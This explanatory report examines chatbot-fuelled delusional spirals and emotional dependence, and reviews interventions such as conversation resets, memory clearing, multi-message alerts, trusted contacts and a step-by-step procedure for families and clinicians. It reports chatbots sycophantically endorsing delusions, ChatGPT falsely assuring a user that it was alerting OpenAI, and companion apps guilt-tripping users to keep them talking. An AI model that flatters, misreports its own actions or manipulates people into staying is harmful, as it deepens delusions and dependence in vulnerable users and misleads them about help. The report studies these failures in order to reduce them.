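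Training won't prevent every bad reply, so a model also has to be able to recover from one. Recovery is awkward because a chatbot that praises someone's theory for a week and then calls it false will probably upset them. Therapists call such moments ruptures. Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, gave three recent models 21 short mental health conversations containing ruptures and asked 22 experts to judge the models' attempts at repair. The models were good at naming the type of rupture, but the experts rated their repairs only moderately effective. The replies tended to be scripted and to start solving the problem too soon. The study didn't test recovery from a delusion, which is presumably harder.

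A less agreeable model may also be less comforting to people who aren't in any danger, which is its main drawback. To see whether a change is working, a tester can use the checklist that Kirgis and colleagues gave their graders. It counts pushback, de-escalation, redirection to safer subjects and suggestions to seek help on one side, and escalation, praise, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice on the other. Graders rate the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. If the pushback appears once and then fades when the user returns to his theory, the model has not recovered.

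### Educating and treating the user

A user who expects flattery should give it less weight. Warnings are the simplest way to create that expectation, but trials of them have produced different results. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three labels on a sycophantic chatbot with no label. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how far its advice swayed them. The result is evidence that any benefit was very small, because the researchers had decided to call a label ineffective only if the data ruled out even a small improvement of 0.15 standard deviations.

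By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning did help. Participants saw either the warning or nothing, then had at least three exchanges with a language model that tried to persuade them to change their attitudes or beliefs.

The two results may be compatible. Someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing against him can prepare to resist, but a sycophantic chatbot agrees with him, so he doesn't feel any pressure. If that is right, warnings will help least in delusional spirals. Chandra and colleagues' simulations also suggest this, since even a fully informed simulated user sometimes spiralled.

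Dohnány and colleagues recommend teaching people to see a chatbot as a system playing a role, not as a person. This might help users who think their chatbot has become conscious. It would probably have helped Brooks less, since he trusted ChatGPT's opinion of his mathematics. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious.

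Educating users costs little, but it relies on the person least able to recognize the problem. By the time a user most needs a warning, he may have hardly slept for days. Education has most clearly failed when a user can explain exactly how chatbots flatter people but is sure that his own chatbot is an exception.

Clinicians can offer more than a warning, but only if they know that a patient uses a chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues want psychiatric assessments to cover how much a patient uses one and for what, how personalised it is, and how it has affected the patient's beliefs, behaviour and social life. Patients in a first psychotic episode are probably the most important to ask, because they made up most of the cases of AI psychosis at Vanderbilt.

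These questions take a few minutes, and a willing patient can bring the chat log. There seems to be no trial of whether asking them improves recovery, so the case for them rests on common sense. It is easy to see from the notes when a clinician hasn't asked them properly. If the only entry is "uses ChatGPT", the next clinician can't tell whether the patient was looking up recipes or receiving messages about his destiny.

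### Interrupting the conversation

The mildest interruption is a reminder to take a break, which OpenAI has added to long ChatGPT sessions. OpenAI's October 2025 report gives no separate figure for the effect of these reminders, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that users can easily ignore them.

A break also changes the user more than the chatbot. He may sleep, eat or talk to someone, but the chatbot's context stays the same. If he returns to the same conversation, all the chatbot's earlier endorsements are still in it.

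A new conversation removes them. The model that Mehta and colleagues fitted to the chat logs gives an idea of how much difference this could make. Each time the chatbot endorses the delusion, it raises the log-odds that it will do so again. The increase is 1.25 multiplied by exp(−0.27), or about 0.763, for every turn since. After a long run of replies that all endorse the delusion, the total is:

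1.25 × (0.763 + 0.763² + 0.763³ + …) ≈ 4.03

Adding the chatbot's baseline of −2.57 gives 1.46, which corresponds to an 81% chance that the next reply will also endorse the delusion. In a new conversation the run contributes nothing, and the baseline alone corresponds to a chance of about 7%.

The same arithmetic gives the chance if the chatbot stays in the old conversation but stops endorsing the delusion.

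| Situation | Chance that the next reply endorses the delusion |
|---|---|
| Old conversation, after a long run of endorsements | 81% |
| Old conversation, after one reply without an endorsement | 62% |
| After three such replies in a row | 32% |
| After five | 18% |
| After ten | 9% |
| New conversation, nothing carried over | 7% |
| New conversation, user opens by endorsing the delusion | 12% or 21% |

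So about ten replies in a row without an endorsement would have nearly the same effect as starting a new conversation, which works immediately. Such a run is unlikely to happen by chance, because the chance of even three in a row is about one in 25, even when the user doesn't keep bringing the subject up.

The last row has two figures because two versions of Mehta and colleagues' paper give different estimates of the user's influence on the chatbot. The lower figure uses the very uncertain estimate of 2.57, and the higher uses 5.68 (interval 4.35 to 7.01). On either estimate, a user who already has the delusion when the conversation starts undoes part of the benefit with his first message.

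More importantly, the drop from 81% to 7% follows from the reset that Mehta and colleagues assumed but did not test. Stored memory can carry the delusion into a new conversation, and so can the user, whose beliefs don't reset. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), an earlier study of these logs, participants used elaborate rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot into a new session.

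Shnaidman (2026) tested resets directly in *Reset Is Not Recovery*. Seven small, openly available models answered multiple-choice questions from two collections, making 14 pairings of model and collection. In each conversation, a user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer. Shnaidman then tried several ways of undoing the pressure and checked whether the model went back to answering almost exactly as it would have without the pressure.

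| Way of undoing the pressure | Pairings that recovered |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to disregard the claim, withdrawing it, or asking the model to check itself | 2–3 of 14 |
| Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary | 11 of 14 |
| Rebuilding the task from the facts | 12 of 14 |
| Removing the conversation | 14 of 14 |

The perfect score in the last row is unsurprising, because a model with the conversation removed is in nearly the same position as one that never had it. The first row matters more because it shows that "Ignore what I said earlier" is a poor substitute for a new conversation, even when the user means it. Behaviour returned to normal only after every message containing the pressure was deleted.

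Adding trustworthy information about the question while keeping the whole conversation also worked well, raising accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9%. But Shnaidman took that information from the answer key, and no such key exists for a new theory of numbers. The models were also much smaller than those behind ChatGPT, and the questions were factual, with no emotional stakes.

A test on a larger model suggests a smaller benefit. Moore and colleagues found that 100 extra messages of history raised delusional behaviour in GPT-5.4 by about 4 percentage points, after allowing for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. That is far less than the difference between 81% and 7%, though GPT-5.4 was continuing other chatbots' conversations and is less easily drawn into delusional behaviour than GPT-4o. Starting a new conversation is still worth trying, because it's free and takes seconds.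 It hasn't worked if the user pastes the old theory into the new conversation or starts looking for the chatbot he had before.

To start afresh in a new conversation, the user also has to switch off the chatbot's memory, because Bensal and colleagues found that stored notes can carry over the user's mistakes. Without memory, the user loses continuity between conversations, which matters little to someone writing work emails but a great deal to someone attached to a companion chatbot.

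Clearing memory can also remove warning signs. A question about medicine doses may look harmless unless the chatbot has a record that the user was suicidal the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial solution called safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, they improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for possible harm to others. The announcement doesn't give the starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. The summaries also don't cover delusions or dependence, so they would not have helped Brooks.

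### Alerts based on many messages

A spiral can consist of replies that each look harmless, so a system that checks one message at a time may miss it. An alert based on the whole conversation could catch it earlier. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested this idea on 30 invented dialogues. In ten, the user formed a one-sided attachment to the chatbot, in ten the chatbot was only sycophantic, and in ten there was neither problem. After every message, a Claude model judged five times whether the conversation so far showed such an attachment.

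When an alert required all five judgements to agree, the system caught all ten attachments and raised no false alarms. When a majority was enough, the system wrongly stopped six of the other 20 conversations, all of them sycophantic. When a single vote was enough, it wrongly stopped 12.

The perfect result probably won't hold up outside the test. Claude both wrote and judged the dialogues, and the system usually detected the attachment within three messages, whereas real dependence can take months to develop. For example, one invented user announced in his first message that the chatbot was now the only source he trusted. The method also uses about ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as an ordinary chatbot.

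The conversation can continue after an alert. *AI Psychosis* tested a system that adjusted the chatbot's replies as a conversation became riskier. The system reduced the growth of delusion-related language without retraining, though this was shown only in simulated users. Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue that responses to emotional overreliance should become stronger only when several worrying behaviours recur together.

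When a problem is rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags, which is a reason to start with gentle interventions. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. OpenAI estimates that 700 in every million weekly users show such signs. The detector would find 630 of them and flag 9,993 other people, so about 94% of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its detectors to a medical test for a rare disease. A slightly more careful reply would do little harm to the 9,993 people wrongly flagged, but suspending their accounts or calling the police could do a lot.

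The other drawback is surveillance, since a company can't detect a pattern over weeks without examining weeks of private conversation. Stanford HAI reports that the Stanford researchers who recommended detection filters accept that privacy concerns could be an obstacle. Mehta and colleagues warn that automated labels could stigmatise people and lead to unjustified account restrictions, especially in groups that are poorly represented in the data. They consider their own labelling system unfit for diagnosis, screening or automatic enforcement. To limit the intrusion, they suggest analysing only yes-or-no labels and not the text itself. But a company could use the same labels to find vulnerable users and keep them talking.

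An alert system is failing if its reviewers spend most of their time on false alarms, or if it flags conversations and nothing happens.

### Involving other people

Another person can check the belief against something outside the conversation, which neither the user nor the chatbot does reliably, and can notice that the user has stopped eating. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, launched in May 2026, that makes it easier to involve another person in an emergency. A user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so in under an hour, and decide whether to send the contact a short notice without a transcript.

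The design is careful, since the user chooses the contact in advance and can remove them at any time, and a person reviews each case before anyone else hears of it. OpenAI admits that a notice may not always reflect what the user is going through. The announcement has no figures on outcomes, and the people most at risk may never nominate anyone. The feature also covers only self-harm, so a user who is delighted because he believes he has broken modern encryption won't trigger it.

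A user may also wrongly think he has called for help. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT falsely assured Brooks that it was alerting OpenAI. Anyone who needs to reach a company's staff should therefore contact them outside the chat.

Families can do more than an automatic notice, but they can also make things worse. The research on expressed emotion concerns diagnosed illness, but it is still a good reason to teach relatives what to say before asking them to step in. They also need to see more than the screenshots that convinced Brooks's four friends. The intervention has failed if the person contacted comes away excited by the theory or the user starts hiding his conversations.

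### Withdrawal and contradiction

Taking a harmful chatbot away from a dependent user can be cruel. Nguyen and colleagues note that some users suffered anxiety and sleep problems as well as grief when Soulmate shut down. An isolated user may lose his main source of comfort when his family deletes the app. Gradually reducing use, with an end date agreed in advance, seems kinder than a sudden stop, although no trial appears to have compared the two. A prompt stop is easier to justify in a delusional spiral, because every further day of conversation may strengthen the belief.

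The other obvious response is to tell the user he is wrong. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work. They cite a psychotherapy paper that advises clinicians to resist the "negation reflex", because people who feel pressured tend to push back. Brooks's brother told him to snap out of it, but that didn't work.

OpenAI doesn't entirely follow this advice. In its published example of a good reply, a frightened user says that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges his fear, then gently but directly contradicts him: "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." Avoiding the question is also risky, because the chatbot may seem to agree. A reasonable compromise is to take the fear seriously, decline to endorse the belief, and ask what else might explain it.

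Contradicting users may also work better when they have asked for it. Brooks accepted Gemini's verdict after he asked the question himself as a hypothetical, so he had no position to defend. This is only one case, but it suggests helping users ask a better question before giving them the answer.

### A procedure for a case in progress

No trial has compared these interventions with one another, so the following order relies partly on judgement. It puts urgent and reversible steps first.

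1. Deal with any immediate danger. If the user is suicidal, is threatening someone or has gone days without sleep, get emergency or psychiatric help before discussing the chatbot.
2. Save the whole log, the stored memories and the settings before changing anything.
3. Work out what is keeping the pattern going now, which may not be what started it.
4. Make the mildest change likely to interrupt it, preferably one that the user agrees to and can reverse.
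5. Involve someone the user trusts, and give that person a definite task.
6. Decide in advance what failure would look like and when to check for it. If the change fails, try another link in the loop.
7. Report the case to the company, outside the chat. Dohnány and colleagues also propose a public reporting scheme like the one that British doctors and patients use for side effects of drugs.

Suppose Brooks's brother had followed this procedure in mid-May 2025. He would first have asked about sleep, cannabis and thoughts of suicide, and called a doctor if the answers were alarming. If they weren't, he would have asked Brooks to save the log. By then, the pattern probably depended less on the original idea about pi than on ChatGPT's accumulated agreement and Brooks's habit of asking it for reassurance. The mildest change would have been for Brooks to ask a different chatbot, or ChatGPT in a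 new conversation with its memory off, how likely it was that someone with no mathematical training had broken modern encryption. He could have asked this without saying that the theory was his.

The brother could then have asked a mathematician to test one specific claim, such as whether the method could decode a particular message, which would have been a better task than judging whether Brooks was a genius. If Brooks had explained away both answers and gone back to the old conversation, the next step would have been a psychiatric assessment, with the log available to the clinician. The brother could have reported the case to OpenAI's support staff whether or not Brooks recovered.

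Suppose a widower has become dependent on a companion app that he talks to every evening. He has stopped seeing his sister, sleeps four hours a night and has twice tried to cut down. His doctor should ask directly about suicidal thoughts, since he is bereaved and alone. If he isn't in danger, nobody needs to delete anything, and he may want to keep a copy of the conversations in any case. The pattern may persist because his evenings are empty and the app makes him feel guilty when he says goodbye. He could agree to stop at eleven, turn off the app's notifications and have dinner with his sister twice a week.

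He will probably miss the late conversations at first, and that alone doesn't mean the plan has failed. After a month, his doctor should check whether he is sleeping longer and whether the dinners are happening. If he has cancelled them and is using the app in secret, the doctor could offer treatment for grief or depression and help him cut down more slowly or switch to a chatbot that doesn't pressure him to stay. He should also report the app's guilt-inducing goodbyes to the company, because only the company can remove them for other users.
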